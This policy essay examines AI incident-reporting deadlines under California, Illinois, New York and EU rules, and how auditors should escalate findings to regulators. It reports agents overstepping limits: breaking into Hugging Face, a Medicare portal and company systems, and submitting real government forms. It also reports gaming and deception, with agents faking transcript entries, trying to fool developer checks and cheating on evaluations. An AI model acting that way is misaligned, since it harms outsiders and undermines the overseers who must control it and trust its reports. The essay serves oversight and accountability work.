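Suppose the update agent runs on a frontier model and, on 1 March 2027, starts restarting a hospital's machines without approval. Staff can't stop it for several hours, and a patient is injured. On 5 March, an engineer reads the trace and has good reason to believe the agent caused the injury. A committee at the developer confirms this on 12 March.

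| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: 72 hours from reasonable belief | 5 March | 8 March |
| New York: 72 hours from determination | 12 March | 15 March |
| EU code: 15 days from awareness, if the injury is serious | 5 March | 20 March |
| California: 15 days from discovery | 5 or 12 March | 20 or 27 March |
| An imaginary rule: 72 hours from occurrence | 1 March | 4 March |

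California's date is uncertain because SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company discovers an incident when it has strong evidence or only when it is sure. A developer could gain time under New York's rule by delaying the committee meeting. Illinois's rule is harder to manipulate because an outsider can judge whether a reasonable person who knew what the engineer knew on 5 March would have believed an incident had occurred.

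If the deadline runs from when the incident occurs, a company can't meet it when nobody has noticed the incident. In this example, the deadline would pass a day before the engineer understood the trace. But if it runs from when the company learns of the incident, a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. A legislator could address this by starting the clock when the company knew *or should have known*, or by requiring regular searches of old traces. The search requirement would be easier to audit.

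A deployer sometimes learns of an incident before the developer does. If a hospital has modified the model, the developer may know little about what happened, and New York's December terms allow it to describe the limits of its knowledge in the report. The state laws don't require the hospital, as the deployer, to report anything to these offices, so a deployer's contract should require it to tell the developer promptly.

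### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into another company, spread through its servers and copied private code, but California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the state's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which they summarize as death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

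The incident clearly falls outside the first three categories, because no injuries came to light and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is conduct a catastrophic risk can involve, but the harm was far too small to qualify. Their escape was arguably a loss of control, but this counts only if it causes death or injury.

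The fourth category is less clear. The agents were in a test, but ExploitGym was designed to see whether they could break into target programs, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. During the test, some agents faked entries in their own transcripts, and many looked for a way to fool a check that they believed OpenAI would run. Both are at least close to using deception against the developer's monitoring. However, the known fakes were small trials that hid nothing important, and investigators found few signs that agents tried to conceal the attack from people. Whether this demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and the officials' answer is defensible. But it doesn't mean that everything an agent does during a test is exempt.

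The date of discovery would also have been hard to settle. OpenAI suspected its own agents by 20 July, but the outside investigators didn't find the faked entries until August. If those entries had made the incident reportable, the 15 days might have started weeks after the attack became public.

Another reporting requirement in SB 53 could have provided some of this information. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But these summaries need not describe any particular incident, and a quarterly summary would arrive too late to help a company under attack.

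OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. A break-in that reaches another company's production servers fits the EU code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much better than any of California's four categories. But GovAI points out that the European rules don't require an independent investigation afterwards, so officials can be left relying on the developer's account.

### The Medicare portal

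Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website in June, but the site's owner didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, to research spending on medical care. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

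| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
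| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The agent had made the server run commands sent through the public reporting page. OpenAI told the agency that the agent read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed information that included aggregate health statistics and file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

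SB 53 therefore almost certainly didn't require a report. If it had, a deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Under Illinois's 72-hour rule, the deadline would have been 15 August. Either way, the developer would have reported to an American state. Neither state's reporting provisions require the developer to tell the victim, and the officials' power to share reports doesn't mention foreign governments. A law meant to help victims limit the damage would also need to require developers to notify them directly.

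Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI has a partial excuse for the first 54 days of the delay, because it found the breach only by searching records of billions of past agent runs, and a less careful company might never have found it. The next 29 days are much harder to justify, because its security team already had the incident on record.

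The Australian government also lost time. Its systems had failed to detect the breach, and OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like a routine report. Senior officials didn't hear about it for about another week. A legal deadline would have prevented only part of this delay. Governments also need a single address for serious AI incidents, with somebody on duty, and a form that requires the sender to state at the top whether an agent has already broken in.

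### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The earliest breach dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Under most of these laws, the time before Anthropic discovered the breaches wouldn't count, so the gap alone doesn't show that it was slow to report.

Like the Medicare case, the breaches seem to fall outside SB 53 because nobody reported a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The tests were meant to elicit hacking against simulated targets. A law that exempted everything done during a hacking test would also have excused the attacks on real companies. It makes more sense to exempt actions that stay inside the test environment and count any that reach a real third party.

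In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder case. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy didn't load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's public site and submitted that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

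The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training. Congress hasn't passed a law to back the Force's demand, so a company that ignored it would risk the government's displeasure but not a fixed penalty.

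### Proposals to widen the duty

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring companies to report more kinds of incident, according to CalMatters. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that these would include loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face break-in. California's report also proposes extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who might know about an incident a company failed to report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting".

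The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. Under the current definition, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report either the Hugging Face or the Medicare breach, even with a 48-hour deadline. The state would probably have received both reports under the wider definition with the old 15-day deadline, one by early August and the other by 27 August.

The first report should require very little, because a developer could reasonably object that 48 hours isn't long enough to understand what 1,200 agents did. OpenAI and its investigators needed more than a month, and even then they disagreed about some of the numbers. But a company can say within two days that its agents have reached another company's servers, that it has stopped them, and that it doesn't yet know why they did it. An early report with a few mistakes is still useful to a victim looking for the source of an attack, as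 long as the law allows corrections and doesn't punish honest errors.

Several proposals are before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, but none has become law. CNA describes a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that a requirement to report incidents to Congress could win more than two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, enough to override a presidential veto, though he says this is uncertain.

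A federal rule could replace several state reports with one. California and Illinois let a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has judged equally strict, though Illinois would accept one only if it also required independent audits. The law firm Davis Polk says New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives.

Other countries are moving toward similar requirements. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's approach, and the Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A developer with customers in all these places could have to file five reports on one event, each with a different deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the timelines already vary, from 72 hours in New York to tiered deadlines elsewhere.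 Governments could keep their own deadlines but agree on a common form, which would save the developer's staff some work during an emergency.

### Sorting the reports

Broader notification duties produce more reports for regulators to read. The Carnegie Endowment considers how to sort incident information one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If the Office of Emergency Services puts every report in one queue, a report of an uncontrolled agent on a hospital's network could wait behind a dozen reports of agents that misread a form.

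One workable scheme would sort events by how far the agent got:

| Event | When the developer reports it | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts on an outsider's systems without permission, or staff can't stop it | Within 48 hours | Calls the company the same day and checks that it has warned the victims |
| An agent defeats a control inside the company, and staff then stop it | Within 15 days | Looks for similar reports from other companies |
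| A control blocks an agent's attempt | As a count, every three months | Watches for sudden changes |

Under this scheme, the Medicare break-in, the Hugging Face break-in and the visa forms would belong in the first row, although an official could close the visa case after one phone call. The faked transcript entries would belong in the second row if they had occurred on their own. Because the developer classifies each incident first, the regulator should sometimes ask for the traces behind a minor report to check that the incident was minor.

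The regulator also has to compare reports across companies. If three developers each report that an agent broke out through the same type of package server, a fourth developer that uses that type of server needs a warning. California's annual public report, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymized totals, so it will be too general and arrive too late to provide that warning. The regulator could instead send developers short technical alerts that don't name the company that reported the incident.

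### Near misses

In a near miss, an agent could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are worth reporting mainly because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If agents escaped 50 times a year and one escape in 100 caused serious harm, a regulator told only about serious harm would get one report every two years on average. If it were told about every escape, it would have 100 cases to learn from in that time, probably including several caused by the fault behind the next disaster.

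The alert of 27 June was such a warning before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's staff let the run continue. The agents had not yet harmed anybody outside the company. A legal duty to report within 48 hours would have made the report due on 29 June, 12 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. An official might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's staff and done nothing. But somebody would have had to write down what the agents had done and decide whether it was serious, and leaders who didn't know about the message board might have learned of it.

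One objection to mandatory notification is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. A company whose 1,000 coding agents made ten unapproved changes a day between them, as in the earlier example, would file about 3,650 reports a year. Reporting incidents from tests would add many more, since every model that AISI examined in its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat. California's first expert report on frontier AI warned in 2025 that "adverse events" are hard to define and that governments may lack the resources to monitor reports, according to a summary on the Open Legal Blog Archive.

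This is a good argument against requiring a separate report for every broken rule, but quarterly counts would cover most violations. Concrete triggers would also make it clearer which events must be reported. People would keep arguing about what counts as "any event that suggests increased risk," but they can usually establish whether an agent reached a network it wasn't authorized to use or switched off its own monitoring.

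The more difficult objection is that a reporting requirement might lead companies to test less. Suppose one developer searches all its old traces and finds 40 near misses, while its rival doesn't look and finds none. If the reports lead to headlines or lawsuits, the careful developer is worse off for having looked. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching this way. The threat of lawsuits is also real, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. In Illinois, incident reports will go directly to the attorney general, who can also seek penalties.

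Keeping reports from the public doesn't solve this, because the company may fear prosecution more than bad publicity. Aviation offers a better model. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations they report within ten days. An AI law could similarly promise that a prompt and honest near-miss report won't be used to fine the company for the event it describes. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate violations, harm to outsiders, or known faults that the company leaves unrepaired.

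Even with that protection, the rival that doesn't look for near misses would still have less work and fewer awkward questions to answer. So the law would also have to require a minimum amount of searching, such as a yearly check of every agent's traces for contact with outside systems. An auditor could plant a few harmless violations beforehand and see whether the search finds them.

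## When an auditor should go to the regulator itself

An auditor may learn that an agent is dangerous weeks before any regulator does. Suppose the auditor of the 1,000 coding agents finds that one of them has inserted malicious code into an outsider's software project, and the developer's managers ask for time to decide what to do. The legal deadlines for reporting apply to the developer, so the auditor has to choose between waiting and telling the authorities, and the law at present offers very little guidance.

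### What the laws and contracts require now

No AI law in force appears to oblige an auditor to notify a regulator of its findings. California's two new laws on auditors require them to register and keep records, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* does not list a duty to tell the state about a dangerous finding. An auditor could obey both laws while keeping its report on an escaped agent from the state.

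Auditors may still report voluntarily. California's SB 53 lets members of the public, as well as developers, report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, and an auditor who reported one would have little protection. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but an outside auditor is not the developer's employee.

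In practice, what an auditor may do depends mostly on the audit contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The publicly known terms mainly concern publication and the developer's own board, and Transluce's disclosure policy is about warning the developer, so neither brings findings to a regulator.

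The White House accord follows the same pattern. An independent board committee reviews the outside auditor's reports, and the accord doesn't define the government's role, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that otherwise likes the accord. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found in October that nobody had decided whom the embedded evaluators would report to.

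A court might refuse to enforce a secrecy clause against an auditor who reported a crime or a danger to life. But giving an agent excessive permissions is not a crime, and a small nonprofit auditor can't rely on winning a lawsuit.

### California's proposal for unredacted findings

The proposals in California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would leave auditors much less discretion over whether to go to the regulator. UA.News reports that licensed verifiers would have to give state regulators their findings without redactions. Developers could presumably still keep trade secrets out of any public version.

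In 2024, the California Legislature considered a weaker version of this, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and let the attorney general see the unredacted audit reports on request. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September (Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). Under the bill, the attorney general would have had to know when to ask for a report, a problem that automatic reporting avoids. Nobody outside the company knew that the update agent could delete firewall logs, so the attorney general would have had no particular reason to request that audit.

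Automatic delivery doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an urgent finding in time. If ten IVOs each sent the state 200 findings a year, officials would have 2,000 to read, and one about an agent operating outside human control in a hospital's network might arrive in a quarterly bundle. A law based on the proposal would therefore need a separate, much shorter deadline for urgent findings.

Unredacted findings can also contain instructions for repeating an attack. A state database of unrepaired flaws at every leading AI company would be an obvious target for thieves. The state could reduce this risk by requiring the IVO to report every finding but letting it keep the most sensitive technical details at its offices, where officials could inspect them. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious than California and would give regulators the full report only in some cases.

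The Carnegie Endowment agrees with the general aim and writes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. But the proposal has no legal force, so for now auditors have to decide for themselves when to go to a regulator. Financial auditors had the same problem until legislators solved it.

### How finance settled the question

A company pays its financial auditor and opens its private records to it, and the auditor may then discover that the company is breaking the law. In 1995, the US Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act to specify what the auditor of a public company must do next. The text, in the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, sets out a sequence:

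1. The auditor comes across information indicating that an illegal act may have occurred. It works out whether the act is likely to have happened and how it could affect the accounts.
2. The auditor informs management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
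4. The company has one business day to notify the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. It may also resign, but it must still send the report.

For example, if the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If the auditor hasn't received a copy of the notice by then, it must send the SEC its own report by the end of Wednesday.

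The SEC's rules are clear only about the last two days of the reporting process. The earlier steps depend on what is "practicable", "timely" and "appropriate", so an auditor who wanted to avoid trouble could spend months on them. Robert Herz, who chaired an accountants' committee on SEC regulations, was therefore only partly right when he told the Journal of Accountancy (1997) that the rules made it "very clear at what point auditors have to inform the board and the SEC".

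Auditors rarely send these reports. The SEC estimates the total extra paperwork at five hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*. Reports may be rare because companies fix their problems for fear of being reported, or because auditors avoid reaching conclusions that would require a report.

European law reaches the regulator faster. Article 12 of EU Regulation 537/2014 covers auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Under the text in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Article 12 Report to supervisors of public-interest entities*, the auditor must promptly report any information that may bring about:

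- a material breach of the laws that govern the company's authorization or activities
- a material threat to the company's ability to keep operating, or a material doubt about it
- a refusal by the auditor to give an opinion on the accounts, or an adverse or qualified opinion

The auditor can go to the regulator without first giving the board a chance to respond. Article 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) sets out a slower route for suspected fraud and other irregularities, in which the auditor asks the company to investigate and goes to the authorities if the company doesn't.

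Britain kept a version of Article 12 after leaving the EU (Better Regulation, *Article 12 Report to supervisors of public-interest entities*). Separate British regulations from 2001 require auditors of financial firms to tell the regulator directly when they reasonably believe a firm may have broken a rule in a way that could matter to the regulator's decisions.

Both systems protect an auditor that reports. Under Section 10A, nobody can bring a private lawsuit over what an auditor writes in its report to the SEC. Under Article 12, a report made in good faith does not breach any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure. Section 10A also lets the SEC fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send a required report.

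### What carries over to AI

Requiring the developer to give the auditor a copy of its report to the regulator would work well for AI, because the developer gets the first chance to report and the auditor knows whether it did. The rule on resignation is just as useful. If an AI auditor quit in protest and said nothing, the regulator would be no better informed and the developer could hire a less demanding auditor.

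Europe's rule on refused opinions may be the best one to borrow. If an auditor couldn't reach a conclusion because the developer had withheld traces, the auditor would have to notify the regulator, so developers would have much less to gain from withholding evidence.

The triggers are harder to borrow. Accountants can judge whether an error is material because they have settled standards for how accounts should look and a long history of applying them. AI auditors have nothing comparable, and NPR reports that outside evaluators work without a uniform set of rules. "Illegal act" is also the wrong test, because an agent that can erase its own traces probably breaks no law but should worry an auditor more than many minor offences. A rule for AI would work better if it named concrete events, such as an agent acting on an outsider's systems or staff failing to stop an agent.

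Reporting also needs to be faster than in financial audits, where a false entry in the accounts will usually do little further damage in two days. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in about two days, so the attack would have ended before an auditor had finished going through management and then the board.

An auditor who reports a public company risks losing the client, but the company must still have an audit. A Californian AI developer can dismiss its auditor without hiring another, so an auditor who reports it might end outside scrutiny of the company altogether.

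### A decision procedure for AI auditors

The procedure below combines elements of the finance rules, the state AI laws and proposals for AI auditing. No law or standard prescribes it, and its time periods are judgements. As in the grading of findings, a "serious" problem means lasting loss or harm to outsiders, or something worse.

| Question, in order | What the auditor does | Basis for the step |
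|---|---|---|
| Is serious harm happening or imminent? | If yes, treats the case as urgent | SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, described by National Law Review |
| Is the evidence strong enough? | In an urgent case, gives immediate notice on the strength of one reliable record. In other cases, continues only if the problem is serious and the auditor has reproduced it or has separate records that agree. Otherwise, uses the audit report only | Section 10A's test of what is likely, and its exception for inconsequential acts, in the U.S. Code |
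| Does the developer know? | Tells managers and the board's safety committee in writing, which starts a period of ten business days | Section 10A's duty to inform management and the audit committee |
| Has the developer acted, and made any report it owes? | If yes, and the auditor has verified the repair, reports this to the board. If no, gives notice after the fixed period | Section 10A's copy rule and one-day steps; Project Zero's fixed deadlines for software bugs |
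| Is the developer obstructing or misleading the auditor? | Allows five business days to restore access, then gives notice. If managers have lied about a serious problem, gives immediate notice | Article 12's rule on refused opinions, reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland |
| Does a legal duty apply to the auditor? | Follows the legal deadline if it is earlier | Article 12, as a model; California's proposal, if it becomes law |

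Immediate notice means that the auditor tells the regulator the same day, even if no one yet knows why the agent acted as it did. The auditor should tell the developer at the same time, because usually only the developer can stop the agent.

The standard of evidence is lower in urgent cases because a false report usually does much less harm than a late one. Wrongly reporting an attack in progress wastes an afternoon for several people, but if the auditor waits three days for certainty about a real attack, the victim may lose everything on its servers. When the only evidence of imminent harm is one person's account, the auditor should spend up to 24 hours trying to check it. If the check doesn't rule out the danger, the auditor should notify the regulator and label the notice unconfirmed.

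In other cases, the ten business days give the developer time to correct factual errors and repair the problem. A temporary measure counts as a repair if it works, such as taking the agent offline immediately when redesigning its permissions might take a month. If the period ends without a repair, the auditor makes a formal report to the board. The developer then has one business day to notify the regulator and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor notifies the regulator itself on the next business day.

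### Three cases

#### Out-of-scope actions in 3 of 200 simulated runs

Suppose the auditor gives one of the coding agents 200 difficult jobs in a simulated network. In three runs, the agent puts malicious code into a simulated outside project that its instructions placed out of scope.

Nobody has been harmed, but the same agents are doing real work, so the auditor first searches their live traces for similar behaviour. The test failure rate is 1.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.5% to 4.3%. If ordinary jobs were like the test, 10,000 jobs a day would produce about 150 such attacks. The true number is probably far lower, because the auditor chose hard jobs to provoke failures. If the search finds nothing, the case isn't urgent.

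The traces and the altered project files agree, so the auditor has good evidence that the behaviour occurred and tells the managers and the board's safety committee. If the developer blocks the agents from submitting code to outside projects, the auditor can log in with an agent's account and try to get around the block. This is a better check than repeating the same test, which the agent could pass by luck. Once the auditor has verified the repair, it reports to the board, records the matter in the audit report, and takes it no further.

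The developer might instead reply that the target was imaginary and change nothing. After ten business days, the auditor would start the final steps towards notifying the regulator. The notice should state that every run was simulated and include the interval. A regulator should treat such a notice as a reason to question the developer rather than restrict the agent.

#### The same act against a real outside system

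Suppose the search of live traces finds that an agent submitted malicious code to a real public project last night and that the maintainer accepted it. Anyone who installs the next version will be exposed.

A single event is enough, whatever the failure rate. The company's network recorded the submission and the project's public history contains the same code, so the evidence is stronger than an urgent case requires. The auditor should call the developer's security team and the regulator within the hour, then confirm that somebody has warned the maintainer. If the developer offers to send the warning, the auditor should ask for a copy by the end of the day.

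The notice can be short. The auditor needs to identify the outside system, describe what the agent did and when, explain how they know, and state whether the agent is still running. A confidential notice to a regulator doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers. If the developer objects that attackers could exploit the flaw before anyone repairs it, that is a good reason to delay publication but not the notice.

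In the Medicare case, an auditor who saw the security team's record of the breach on 12 August and followed this procedure would have given notice 29 days before OpenAI did. The auditor would have had to contact the Australian authorities as well as California's.

#### A disputed finding and restricted access

In the third case, the developer disputes the finding that staff failed to stop the update agent in 2 of 20 drills. It then cancels all further drills and cuts off access to the agent's traces.

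The loss of access may justify going to a regulator, because the auditor can no longer find out who is right. The dispute alone doesn't justify it, since developers are sometimes right. The developer might have a good reason for restricting access, such as customers' private data in the traces, so the auditor should first offer to work under stricter confidentiality terms. If the developer accepts an arrangement that lets the auditor test the disputed point, it isn't obstructing the audit.

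Suppose the developer refuses every alternative. The auditor writes to the board on Monday 1 March 2027, lists the records it needs, and allows five business days. If nothing has changed by 8 March, the auditor tells the board that it can't reach a conclusion and why. The developer then has until the end of 9 March to notify the regulator itself. If the auditor hasn't received a copy of that notice, it notifies the regulator on 10 March. The auditor should include the developer's explanation in its notice so that the regulator can judge both sides.

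If the developer dismissed the auditor on 3 March, the timetable would stay the same, because otherwise a developer could avoid any notice by ending the contract. If the auditor found that managers had altered the traces to hide failed drills, it should go to the board and the regulator on the same day, because a waiting period would give those managers more time to destroy evidence.

### Which regulator could act on the notice

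A notice is most useful to an authority that can act on it, and few authorities in the United States can do much quickly today.

| Authority | What it could do with an auditor's notice |
|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Record the incident and pass the information to other agencies; it can't order a shutdown |
| California's attorney general | Sue the developer, or seek penalties if it broke SB 53 |
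| The Illinois and New York offices that receive incident reports from January 2027 | Ask whether the developer should have reported the incident itself |
| The EU's AI Office | Demand information and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| The Federal Trade Commission | Act against a company that broke a public promise, possibly including the White House accord |
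| Police and national cybersecurity agencies | Investigate a break-in and help the victim |

If an attack is in progress, the auditor should therefore contact the police or a cybersecurity agency before the Office of Emergency Services. If a developer won't fix a serious problem, the attorney general is probably the most useful official to notify in California, and showed a willingness to act by suing OpenAI in November. California's Government Operations Agency will supervise auditors, but neither of the new auditor laws makes it a safety regulator for developers.

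California's November report would fill the gap by letting officials halt a model immediately. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect before judicial review, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

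CalMatters adds that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain their own systems. An auditor's notice would often be the best evidence of a refusal, since the auditor would know what it had told the developer and when. The Governor of California also wants companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models. The failed drills in the third case would matter much more under such a law, because a developer can't comply with an order to stop an agent if its staff can't stop it.

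### Objections and possible protections

The most serious objection is that auditors who report developers will lose access. Developers admit most outside evaluators voluntarily, and a developer that expects its evaluator to report it can choose one less likely to do so, or none. The outside investigators at OpenAI acknowledged that a similar worry influenced some of their drafting. Staff might also stop speaking candidly if they thought any remark could reach the attorney general.

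One auditor's promise to report to the regulator doesn't solve this, since developers can avoid that auditor. A legal duty on every auditor would, because none could attract clients by promising silence. This is the main advantage of California's proposal over a voluntary procedure. Audits would also have to be compulsory, or developers could escape the duty by not being audited. Staff candour is harder to protect, but the auditor can base its notice on records instead of interviews wherever possible and leave out the names of staff who helped.

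Auditors also risk raising false alarms, because most suspicions turn out to be wrong. If ten of 100 suspected serious problems are real, a check that confirms 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others will produce nine correct notices and nine false alarms. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would cut the false alarms to about one, but it would also reduce the correct notices to about eight. The second check is worthwhile for test results, where a few more days do little harm, but it takes too long during an attack.

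Notifying the regulator in stages can reduce the damage from mistakes. The first notice would be confidential, marked as confirmed or unconfirmed, and limited to the basic facts. The auditor would send a fuller report within, say, ten business days, and would withdraw the notice if it proved wrong. Regulators should not publish anything or punish anyone based on the first notice alone, though they could use it to warn a victim. If California gets the proposed shutdown power, false alarms could do much more harm, which is a good argument for the court review in the proposal.

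A developer could also sue an auditor for notifying the regulator, claiming breach of contract, or damage to its reputation if the notice leaked. The legal costs alone could close a small nonprofit auditor. Legislators could protect auditors as the finance rules do. Europe's rule, which protects only auditors who report in good faith, seems better suited to AI than Section 10A's broader immunity, because AI auditing has no settled standard and an auditor might have ties to a rival developer. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose legal safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practice. Any penalty for failing to notify should at first apply only to auditors who wilfully stay silent, since honest auditors will disagree about which problems are serious.

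California's proposal to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees would help only some auditors. It might not cover a verifier assigned by the state, and a ban on retaliation against individuals wouldn't necessarily stop the developer from choosing another firm the next year. A law should name auditors and forbid developers from ending an audit because the auditor notified the regulator.

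Developers can also reasonably worry about trade secrets. SB 53's exemption from the public-records law might not cover an auditor's letter about a lesser problem, such as the failed shutdown drills, but legislators could extend it to any good-faith notice from an auditor. Auditors can also leave nearly all secrets out of their notices, because a regulator can act on a report that an agent broke into a named company without knowing how the developer trained the agent.

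Until such laws exist, auditors can ask for some of this protection in their contracts. The most important terms would be:

- The auditor may notify any competent authority in good faith, and this does not breach the contract's secrecy clauses.
- The developer receives a copy of the notice but has no right to approve or delay it.
- The right to notify continues after the contract ends.
- The developer will not sue over a notice given in good faith, or end the audit because of one.

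A contract can't bind third parties, so a supplier or customer named in the notice could still sue. It also doesn't help if the developer refuses to sign. An auditor that accepts the work without these terms should say in the audit report that it had no contractual right to go to a regulator.
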